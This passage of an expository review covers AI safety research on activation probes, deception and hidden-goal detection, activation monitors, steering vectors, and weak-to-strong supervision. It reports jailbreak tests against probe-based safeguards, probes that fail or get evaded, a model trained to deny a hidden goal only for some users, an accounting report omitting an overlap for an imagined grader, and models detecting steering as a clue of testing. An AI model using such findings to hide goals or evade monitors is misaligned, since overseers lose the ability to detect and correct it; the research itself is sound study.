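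The system also held up well against paid attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. A vulnerability counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older system without probes had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find three or four, but would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. These results are encouraging, but the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater security.

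Anthropic argues that internal probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This isn't always true, the tests on Gemini suggest, since the probe missed twice as many story-based attacks as the text classifier did. The results may differ because Anthropic trained its probe on much more varied attacks and applied it to the answer as well as the prompt, while Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts.

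Probes remain in use on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same arrangement for cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a language model make the final decision together. Anthropic gave extra weight in training to long tasks that the model carries out alone, because they could enable widespread abuse.

### Can a probe recognise a lie?

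A false statement can look just like a true one, so reading the text may not be enough to detect a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect statements that a model believes to be false, regardless of intent. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if training has instilled it. Their training data contain 163,016 conversations, nearly all artificial, in which anyone could identify the falsehood from the transcript or from common knowledge.

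To test a statement, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe on both possible replies, "Yes" and "No". The final score is the difference between the two readings, so anything about the conversation that raises both equally cancels out. For example, readings of 3.5 and 2.1 give the same score as 1.5 and 0.1.

In the hardest practical test, AI agents had a legitimate task and secret instructions to complete a harmful one as well. After each step, the probe read the model's activations as the model processed a question about whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for. On Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

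That small gap is larger at thresholds that a company might use. When each monitor could flag 1% of harmless steps, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large language model, did by reading the transcript. The comparison favours probes somewhat, because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's written reasoning. A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a long task. If errors at different steps were independent, an honest agent would trigger at least one false alarm in about 40% of 50-step tasks.

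Some of these probes are more complex than a single direction. The largest is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens. On most of the bigger models, it had little advantage over a set of linear probes, with AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, though, the transformer scored 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89.

Earlier deception probes also scored nearly perfectly on some tests and then failed on others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that linear probes had reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out examples. In another experiment, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after the models were trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, though the training never rewarded them for fooling the probe. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing because it means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

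A probe can fail this badly even if the truth is still present in the activations. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it gives, so a probe may learn to track either one. The two differ only when the model lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero because they had learned the wrong direction, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer.

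Researchers haven't settled whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they matched probes to types after seeing the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with a single probe by using more data, and performance was still improving when they ran out of training data.

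A model can also have a goal that it acts on only in certain situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to recommend a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the probe caught only 2% of the false denials, so an auditor who tested only free accounts would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that with free customers the model is playing a character that doesn't believe it has the goal.

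In tests on eight models with hidden goals, probes didn't clearly beat a simpler method. The small transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. The simpler method, which asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", had a median of 0.913.

A small probe also detects only what its builders chose to look for. Anthropic looked for problems it hadn't anticipated in Claude Opus 5 by using a natural-language autoencoder, which turns the activation at each token into a short description in words. In one accounting task, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would mention that two charges overlapped, but its report counted both without mentioning the overlap. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader who probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Such descriptions can suggest what to investigate,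 but they need checking because they sometimes contain made-up details.

### What does access to the original run add?

Probes take little compute, which is a good reason to use them to read activations. Another possible reason is that the activations from the run that produced an answer contain information that a later reading of the transcript would miss. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*

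In their main task, a user describes a personal dispute, asks whether the writer was in the wrong, and hints at the answer they want. The monitor must predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers check this prediction against the model's answer when run without the hint. Their monitors are adapters that work through the entire target model after the conversation ends, so they are far larger than a linear probe.

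One monitor read the computations from the original run. The others read a new run of the same model on an altered transcript. The first alteration was a paraphrase, the second put the exact text into a single message, and the third kept everything the same but added a system prompt that described the conversation as a replay. Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each version, always to predict the behaviour in the original run. The AUROCs were:

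| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased transcript | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run was best in every model, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. A monitor could learn to tell whether the researchers had added a random vector to an activation or subtracted it, even though the transcript contained no clue, so the monitors were not simply unable to read hidden information.

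These monitors therefore get most of what they need from the same model processing the same text, which a replay largely reproduces. A developer who keeps transcripts could apply a new monitor to old conversations and lose little accuracy. During live use, the original activations are still better because they are already available and a replay takes extra computation. The experiment provides less evidence about monitors outside the model, since even the altered versions ran through the target model.

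Access to the original run helped more when the model's behaviour depended on the exact wording. Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. Every monitor did worse on these, and the score of the one based only on the model's confidence fell by up to 0.275. The monitor with access to the original computations did best in all four models, often by a wider margin than before. An average over all conversations hides this advantage because most answers don't depend on the exact wording.

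### Detecting an error without correcting it

If a probe can detect that a model is about to give a false answer, pushing the activation in the opposite direction might correct it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a steering vector. They added this vector just before the model began its answer, at the layer where the probe worked best.

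The best probes had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so they detected some false answers but missed many. The researchers also tried steering each model at six strengths, three in each direction, and it corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The detection results were modest too. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better warning sign than the probe, by 0.023 to 0.101 AUROC. Unlike this probability, the probe can give a warning before the model writes anything, but its AUROC at that point was at most 0.66.

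Roy and colleagues offer two explanations for why steering failed. The direction may accompany false answers without causing them, or the intervention may have been too narrow, since they steered at only one layer and one token position. Repeating the test at the final layer didn't help, but they never steered at several layers or positions at once. They also report only how many answers became correct, not how many changed, so steering may sometimes have had no effect on the text. The correction rate stayed at zero even when the models chose tokens at random, which is odd because a second try should occasionally produce a right answer by luck.

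Many of the questions may also have been impossible to get right, because steering can't make a model recall a fact it never learned, and the test gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Skifstad and colleagues' controller, which steered at many layers, did make answers more truthful on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have learned the truth but repeat the myth anyway. So Roy and colleagues' result doesn't rule out steering towards truth in general, but it does show that a direction that helps detect a problem may not help fix it.

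Suppose one number in the activation tracks how well the model recalls an answer, and a second number always rises and falls with the first. Later layers use only the first number to produce the answer. A probe on the second number would measure recall perfectly, but changing that number would alter only the probe's reading, not the answer.

The weights of a good probe can be misleading for another reason. Suppose the first number is now a useful signal plus some noise, and the second is only that noise. The best linear probe has weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise. Used as a steering vector, these weights would change the second number as much as the first, even though the second has nothing to do with the behaviour. Control engineers avoid this mistake by describing sensors and actuators with separate matrices.

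A developer with a good probe therefore still has to find an intervention and test its effect on the model's text. The intervention doesn't have to change the model's activations. Google's and Anthropic's cascades use the probe's score to decide whether to call a stronger monitor. Roy and colleagues suggest having a model look up documents or decline to answer when a probe predicts a mistake.

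## Do larger models become harder to steer?

Researchers tested most of the steering methods described so far on models with at most 70 billion parameters, and often fewer than 10 billion. The evidence on whether larger models are harder to steer conflicts. One group found that larger models respond better to steering, while a study of Llama 2 found that they respond less. A third group observed a 70-billion-parameter model return to the user's question while a steering vector was still pushing it off topic.

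### Evidence that larger models are easier to steer

The best-known evidence comes from Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues' *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026. They tested 512 concepts on open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek, but not on closed commercial models such as Claude. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* quotes their conclusion that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable".

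To make a vector, they ask the model to comment on a few hundred short statements. Half of the prompts begin with a prefix that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, an algorithm called a recursive feature machine learns a function $f$ that predicts from the activation $x$ whether the prefix was there. It then computes

$$M = \frac{g_1 g_1^{\mathsf T} + \dots + g_n g_n^{\mathsf T}}{n},$$

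where $n$ is the number of prompts and the gradient $g_i$ lists how fast the prediction for prompt $i$ changes with each number in its activation. The algorithm refits $f$ with more weight on the directions that matter most in $M$, and repeats. The direction that matters most at the end becomes the steering vector. If the prediction depends only on the first number in the activation, for example, the vector points along that number. The whole process takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, and the researchers then steer nearly every layer.

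For each concept, the steered model answers five questions, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer shows the concept. The researchers try several steering strengths and keep the best result for each question, which makes a high score easier to get. If each of six strengths had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. A model can therefore score well even if only a very narrow range of strengths works, and the score doesn't measure damage to other abilities.

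The ranking of models also depends on how researchers make the vectors. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reran the 512-concept test with two changes. The original method always read the activation at the same formatting token near the end of the prompt. The new one chooses, at each layer, the token that pays most attention to the prefix. It also replaces the yes-or-no training labels with graded ones, based on how much attention the token paid to the prefix in each prompt. The average scores were:

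| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3% | – | – |
| Token chosen by attention | 78.2% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| The same, with graded labels | 94.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| The same, with three times the data | – | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The small model scores between the two large ones with yes-or-no labels and beats both with graded labels, even when the large models have three times as much data. The two large models are the same size, yet their scores differ by 8 to 10 points in the middle rows, and neither is ahead in all of them. A difference of that size between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model would therefore be weak evidence that size matters.

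A concept that seems impossible to steer may just have a bad vector. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the original method scored 10% on fears. Reading a token two places earlier raised that score to 75% but lowered the score for moods from 99% to 73%.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of sizes because it uses the Pythia models, which their developers trained on the same data in the same order. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect of steering on the probability of a target word grew about 3.4 times. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, although the study counts a concept as steerable if a score that predicts steering success is high enough, whether or not steering works. Both measures levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about models ten or a hundred times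 larger.

### Evidence that they are harder to steer

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend in the chat versions of Llama 2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used questions with two possible answers, one of which refused a harmful request. They added a difference-of-means vector at one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in the probability of the refusing answer. They summarise the results with the curve

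$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the parameter count. They don't give the units of $x$, but only billions make sense. The curve then gives effects of about 21, 9 and 8 percentage points for the three models.

The curve is not evidence of a scaling law. It has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so it would match almost any results in which the effect fell quickly and then levelled off. It also fails outside the range of the data, predicting an impossible 166-percentage-point change in probability for a model with 1 billion parameters.

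Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 7-billion-parameter model, 24 in the 13-billion model and 48 in the 70-billion model. If those later layers caused steering to weaken, most of the decline should occur between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but nearly all of it occurs between 7 and 13 billion on the fitted curve. The researchers did not test whether a stronger vector, or one added at several layers, would restore the effect in the largest model.

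*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes an informal test of different steering strengths on Google's Gemma 3 models. The goal was to make the models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. The test measured how often each model said "owl" at each strength and how well it solved five short programming problems. The smaller models said "owl" at strengths where they could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said it. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of useful strengths also narrowed as model size increased.

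The post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which makes a false fact unusually hard to impose. That fits Bas and Novak's finding that vectors change personality traits more easily than they supply facts. Readers objected that the method was crude. One recommended steering more layers, and another reported that a different technique showed no obvious limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

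### Recovering in the middle of an answer

In these tests, a model resists steering if its answer changes too little. A model can also follow the steering vector at first and then recover. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) studied this recovery in five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

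The models answered 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. For each answer, the researchers chose a feature unrelated to the question and added its direction at every token. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

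In one example, a vector for body positions steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic while it was explaining how to calculate a probability. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75 but still included an irrelevant law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered answers. The rate was below 1% in each of the four smaller models. Without steering, the researchers found no restarts in 7,892 answers across all the models. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

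| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered, told to stop if it went off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steered, 26 chosen features silenced | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features silenced | 7.9% | 4.2% |

The instruction to watch for drift made restarts about four times as common, and the increase was greater in larger models. But about half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer.

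McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with their own questions and on answers shuffled among the questions. Silencing these features cut the rate of successful recovery by 27%, while silencing random features that were active about as often did not reduce it. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to restarts, though they account for only part of them. About half are more active when the model is off topic, and the rest are equally or more active when it is on topic. In a separate test on 20 new questions, silencing all 26 reduced successful recoveries from 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, a difference that could easily be chance.

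Restarts also occur with vectors that don't come from an autoencoder. When steered with vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles, the model recovered successfully in 3.6% of answers. Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

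### Noticing an error and resisting the push

A model that interrupts itself might be responding to the steering vector in its activations, or only to the off-topic text it has already written. To distinguish these, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In a matched test with steering throughout, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and an active vector makes recovery less likely and less successful.

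The model then stays on topic while the vector is still pushing it away, which is harder to explain. The restart puts relevant text into the context, which could keep the rest of the answer relevant. To test this, the researchers used 447 successful recoveries and scored the relevance of later text, all generated with steering on. Text with no helpful context scored 8.7, text that followed a relevant passage written without steering scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Relevant context explains about half of the improvement.

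The remaining half could reflect something inside the model that opposes the vector, but there are simpler explanations. A sentence that admits a mistake and restates the question may give the model more useful context than an ordinary relevant passage does. The comparison may also favour the restarts, because the researchers selected cases where the model had already recovered.

McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The researchers tried only one training method and did not steer the model during training.

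They caution that their results can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Size is also harder to isolate because they steered the models at different depths. They steered the 70-billion-parameter model 41% of the way through its layers, because this produced clearer self-correction, and the others between 48% and 62% of the way through. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to correct it. The count of self-corrections also omits models that recover without saying so. A judge model that looked for these silent recoveries was unreliable, since a human gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the answers it had scored 8 or more.

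A recovery rate of 3.8% is low for a developer who relies on steering, but it may be higher in models newer than Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from December 2024, because later models are much better at detecting their own errors. However, all the vectors in this experiment were irrelevant to the question. A model may be less likely to detect a vector that makes its answer slightly more honest or cautious, because the text stays on topic.

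### Layers that compensate

A model can also counteract a change without writing anything about it. McKenzie and colleagues contrast explicit restarts with the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023: when researchers disable one layer, later layers make up for part of the loss. This shows that a model's response can include a correction, but it doesn't prove that later layers would cancel an added vector, which is a different kind of disturbance.

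Compensation would be a problem even for a developer who could steer harder, because steering harder also increases side effects. Suppose a vector changes the wanted behaviour by 8 units and causes a side effect of 2. If later layers cancel three quarters of the wanted change and none of the side effect, both end up at 2. Making the vector four times stronger restores the wanted change to 8 but also raises the side effect to 8. In a model like this, the useful range of strengths would shrink, as it did in the Gemma 3 test.

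*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) suggests that a later layer that cancelled a steering vector might also remove much of its effect. The study added a vector at one layer of two models and subtracted it at later layers. It found no evidence that the brief addition quickly produced a state that could persist without the vector.

### Models that report a vector

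Some models can detect an added vector even when nothing in their text reveals it. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector for a word is the activation on a request to talk about that word, minus the average activation on the same request for other words. Lindsey added these vectors to proprietary models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept.

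*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models can also detect injected vectors, at moderate rates and with no false alarms. It traces this ability to two groups of features. The first group comes soon after the point where the vector is added and responds to disturbances in many directions. It suppresses the second, later group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". The study also presents evidence that the vectors don't just make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds a small circuit of attention heads behind the same ability in three model families.

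*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter test on Qwen-32B. The vector was active only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so the model had to answer the later question using traces in its stored computations. The effect also appeared in two larger models. When the prompt included a document about introspection, one of them, Qwen-72B, reached 88.6% accuracy, which was higher than Qwen-32B's score.

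However, models that learn to detect steering can also become easier to steer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when they were being steered. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training data, with no false alarms. But the trained models became easier to steer on a test of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points. They also complied with harmful requests more often, even without steering.

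Newer models aren't always better at controlling their own activations. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post, describes a test in which models copied a sentence while following an instruction about what to do internally. In five of seven model families, the newest model scored lowest. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models tested, was among the best performers. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that newer models do their thinking somewhere other than in the activations the test measured.

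Detection still matters when developers use steering to test a model. For example, they might suppress its awareness of being evaluated to see how it behaves when it treats the situation as real. If the model can detect that someone is altering its activations, that may itself be a clue that it is being tested.

### Why the results can all be true

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of steerability. Suppose a small model adopts a behaviour at a steering strength of 1 and a large model needs a strength of 2. Beaglehole and colleagues test several strengths and keep the best result, which would rate the two models equally. Ali and colleagues use a single strength, and if it were 1, only the small model would appear steerable.

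How predictably a model responds to steering is separate from how strongly it responds. Nettasinghe and Joseph's 32-dimensional description worked better in larger GPT-2 models, but it covered only small pushes and a reading inside the model. Suppose a push of 0.1 moves that reading by 0.05 to 0.15 in a small model, depending on the prompt, and always by 0.05 in a large one. The large model is more predictable but less responsive, so steering it may take a stronger push, which could fall outside the range where the prediction holds.

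McKenzie and colleagues measured how steered models behave over hundreds of tokens, which neither kind of test covers. A model can respond strongly and predictably to a vector at each token and still return to the question once it has written enough irrelevant text to detect that it is off topic. A test that scores a single word, or answers of 20 words or less, would leave little room for this recovery.

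### What a clean test of size would need

A fair comparison would start by measuring steering strength the same way in every model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found that, in the Qwen3 family, a vector added at its natural length was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation it changed, with no clear relation to model size. The same nominal strength can therefore push one model more than twice as hard as another. The paper found no detectable trend between size and steerability in this family, but it had too little data to rule out a moderate one.

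Even a steering vector of the right relative size can have an effect that isn't specific to its direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared vectors for a target task with equally long vectors for other tasks. On a scale adjusted for comparison, the target vector had an effect of 0.82 in a Llama model, and the alternatives had effects of at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.54, while three vectors for other purposes had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. Without these controls, both models would have appeared to respond well to the target vector.

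Each model also needs a vector and a choice of layers that suit it. Davarmanesh and colleagues got the best results in Llama-3.1-8B by steering every layer they could, and in Llama-3.3-70B by steering about 70 of its 80 layers. Researchers should choose the vector and layers using one set of questions and measure the results on another, with the same amount of tuning for every model. They should report how success and side effects change across the whole range of steering strengths, and let the models write answers long enough for recoveries to occur.

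The hardest requirement to meet is having enough models. Collecting 5,000 answers from each of five models gives a precise result for each one, but only five points for estimating a trend. Models of different sizes in a commercial family usually come from separate training runs that may differ in data and methods, so researchers would ideally train models of many sizes on the same data, with several runs at each size. The Pythia models come close to this, but they are much smaller than the models developers most want to control.

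## Can a weaker model supply the steering or the supervision?

Experiments on very large models are slow and expensive, so developers would often prefer to do the difficult work on a smaller model. They could find a steering vector in the small model and convert it for use in the large one, or train the large model on the small model's judgements of answers. Both approaches have worked in some experiments, but they fail for different reasons.

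### Converting a steering vector

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, took vectors from Gemma-2-2B and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. An activation has 2,304 numbers in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, so a vector from one doesn't fit the other. The researchers ran both models on the same ten million tokens of text, chose layers at similar relative depths, and fitted a matrix $A$ and an offset $p$ so that

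$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + p.$$

The offset should cancel in a difference-of-means vector $v$, so the converted vector should be $Av$. (Their published formula adds $p$ anyway, which would push every converted vector partly in the same direction.)

Bello and colleagues also tried mapping the small model's features, as identified by a sparse autoencoder, instead of its activations. They picked features for capital letters, dogs and French, and mapped each one to a direction in the large model. These directions steered the large model more effectively than converted activations did. The researchers had expected this, because recovering features from an activation can lose information.

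The main tests compared converted activation vectors with native ones, which were made in the 9B model itself. The converted vector removed refusals as well as the native one, judging by 15 answers at each strength. On multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the model's preferences under the two vectors were highly correlated for most tasks. That correlation is weak evidence, because a model that strongly prefers an answer without steering may keep that preference under either vector. Two vectors with no effect would give a perfect correlation. The refusal test is more convincing because the vector had to change what the model wrote.

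The hypothesis covers only models that share a tokenizer and training data, which may be stricter than necessary. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from three developers. Steering vectors converted with these maps kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, while converted probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted text about the tested concepts much less well than neutral text.

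### Crossing a larger gap

Bello and colleagues left open whether a very small model could steer one with 70 billion parameters. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) crossed a comparable gap in model size with a direction that shortens reasoning. Vitenko used a natural-language autoencoder, which can turn a description of an activation back into an activation. Training an autoencoder of this kind is expensive, so Vitenko trained one only for Qwen3-1.7B.

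Vitenko derived the direction from 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to doubt its work. At each point, Vitenko edited the description so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead of a doubt. The direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals. Vitenko converted it for three larger models and added it at paragraph breaks. The two largest use only 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for each token.

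| Model size | Tokens saved, ordinary maths | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved, competition maths | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8 billion | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30 billion | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235 billion | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made answers longer, so the savings came from the direction itself. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a native difference-of-means vector saved 26.7% of tokens, and one made the same way in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and then converted saved 22.0%, so conversion lost about a sixth of the effect.

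Vitenko took the steering direction from the small model but had to tune its strength on each larger model. The right strength for the largest model was 1.5 times the length of the activation. At twice the activation's length, 39% of that model's answers ran to the token limit. A developer who guessed the strength from the small model could easily miss the useful range.

Results for safety behaviours are less consistent. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, converted directions associated with harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They first steered towards these calls and measured the increase in percentage points:

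| Models | Converted direction | Native direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 to 27 billion | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 billion | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Steering the other way reduced harmful calls by 7.7 points in the larger Ministral model and 35.2 points in the larger Llama model. However, the Llama reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the calls. A direction made from shuffled labels also increased harmful calls in that model by 46.5 points, more than the converted direction did. This makes it hard to conclude that the converted direction captured harmfulness in particular.

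All of these methods require working with the large model. Developers need its activations to fit the map and its answers to choose the steering strength. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a partial exception, which fits the map to the vectors each model uses to score its vocabulary and so needs the large model's weights but not its activations. This method transferred steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

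A linear map from a smaller model also can't produce every vector in the larger one. The matrix from Gemma-2-2B can produce vectors in at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model represents a concept that the smaller one never learned, the smaller model has no vector for that concept, so there is nothing to convert.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

A weak model can also supervise a strong one without any access to its activations. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered is

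$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the student is the large model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.4. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

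The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and they nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the weakest. Students did worst at reward modelling, which means predicting which of two answers people prefer, where they usually recovered only about 10%. This is the task closest to how companies train their models to behave.

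### Exceeding the teacher or copying its mistakes

Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20% of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, no simple rule fits them, and a student that already understands reviews will tend to learn the intended distinction and score well above 80%. But if all the mistakes come from taking sarcastic reviews literally, a student can match every label by doing the same. A capable student can learn to do this, and it will then score 80%.

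Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their weaker teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded agreement. But when the gap between student and teacher was large, accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell during a single pass through the data, as the student began to fit the teacher's mistakes.

One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The reward would presumably also strengthen any mistakes the student was already confident about. Another remedy was to train a series of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next. This helped on chess but not on reward modelling.

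A later paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), proves that under certain assumptions a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed improvement. The proof needs its assumptions because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

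Burns and colleagues warn that their tests may be too easy. The models had read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, so the labels only had to bring out ability the models already had. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit. Future models may also predict a human supervisor's answers better, which would make the supervisor's errors easier to copy. Researchers also can't calculate the PGR for tasks that lack correct labels, and people would most need this kind of supervision on those tasks.

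### Critics instead of labellers

A weak model may be able to detect that an answer has skipped a condition even if it can't solve the problem itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model wrote an answer, a weak model criticised it, and the strong model revised it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. Qwen3-8B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, improved from 71.7% to 75.0% on competition mathematics, or two more problems out of 60.

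Some of this gain probably came from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, but they did test bad critiques, where possible choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On the instruction test, Phi-4 got at least one of 16 attempts right for 77.8% of prompts without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 88.0% with bad ones. But on the science questions, bad critiques erased the whole gain.

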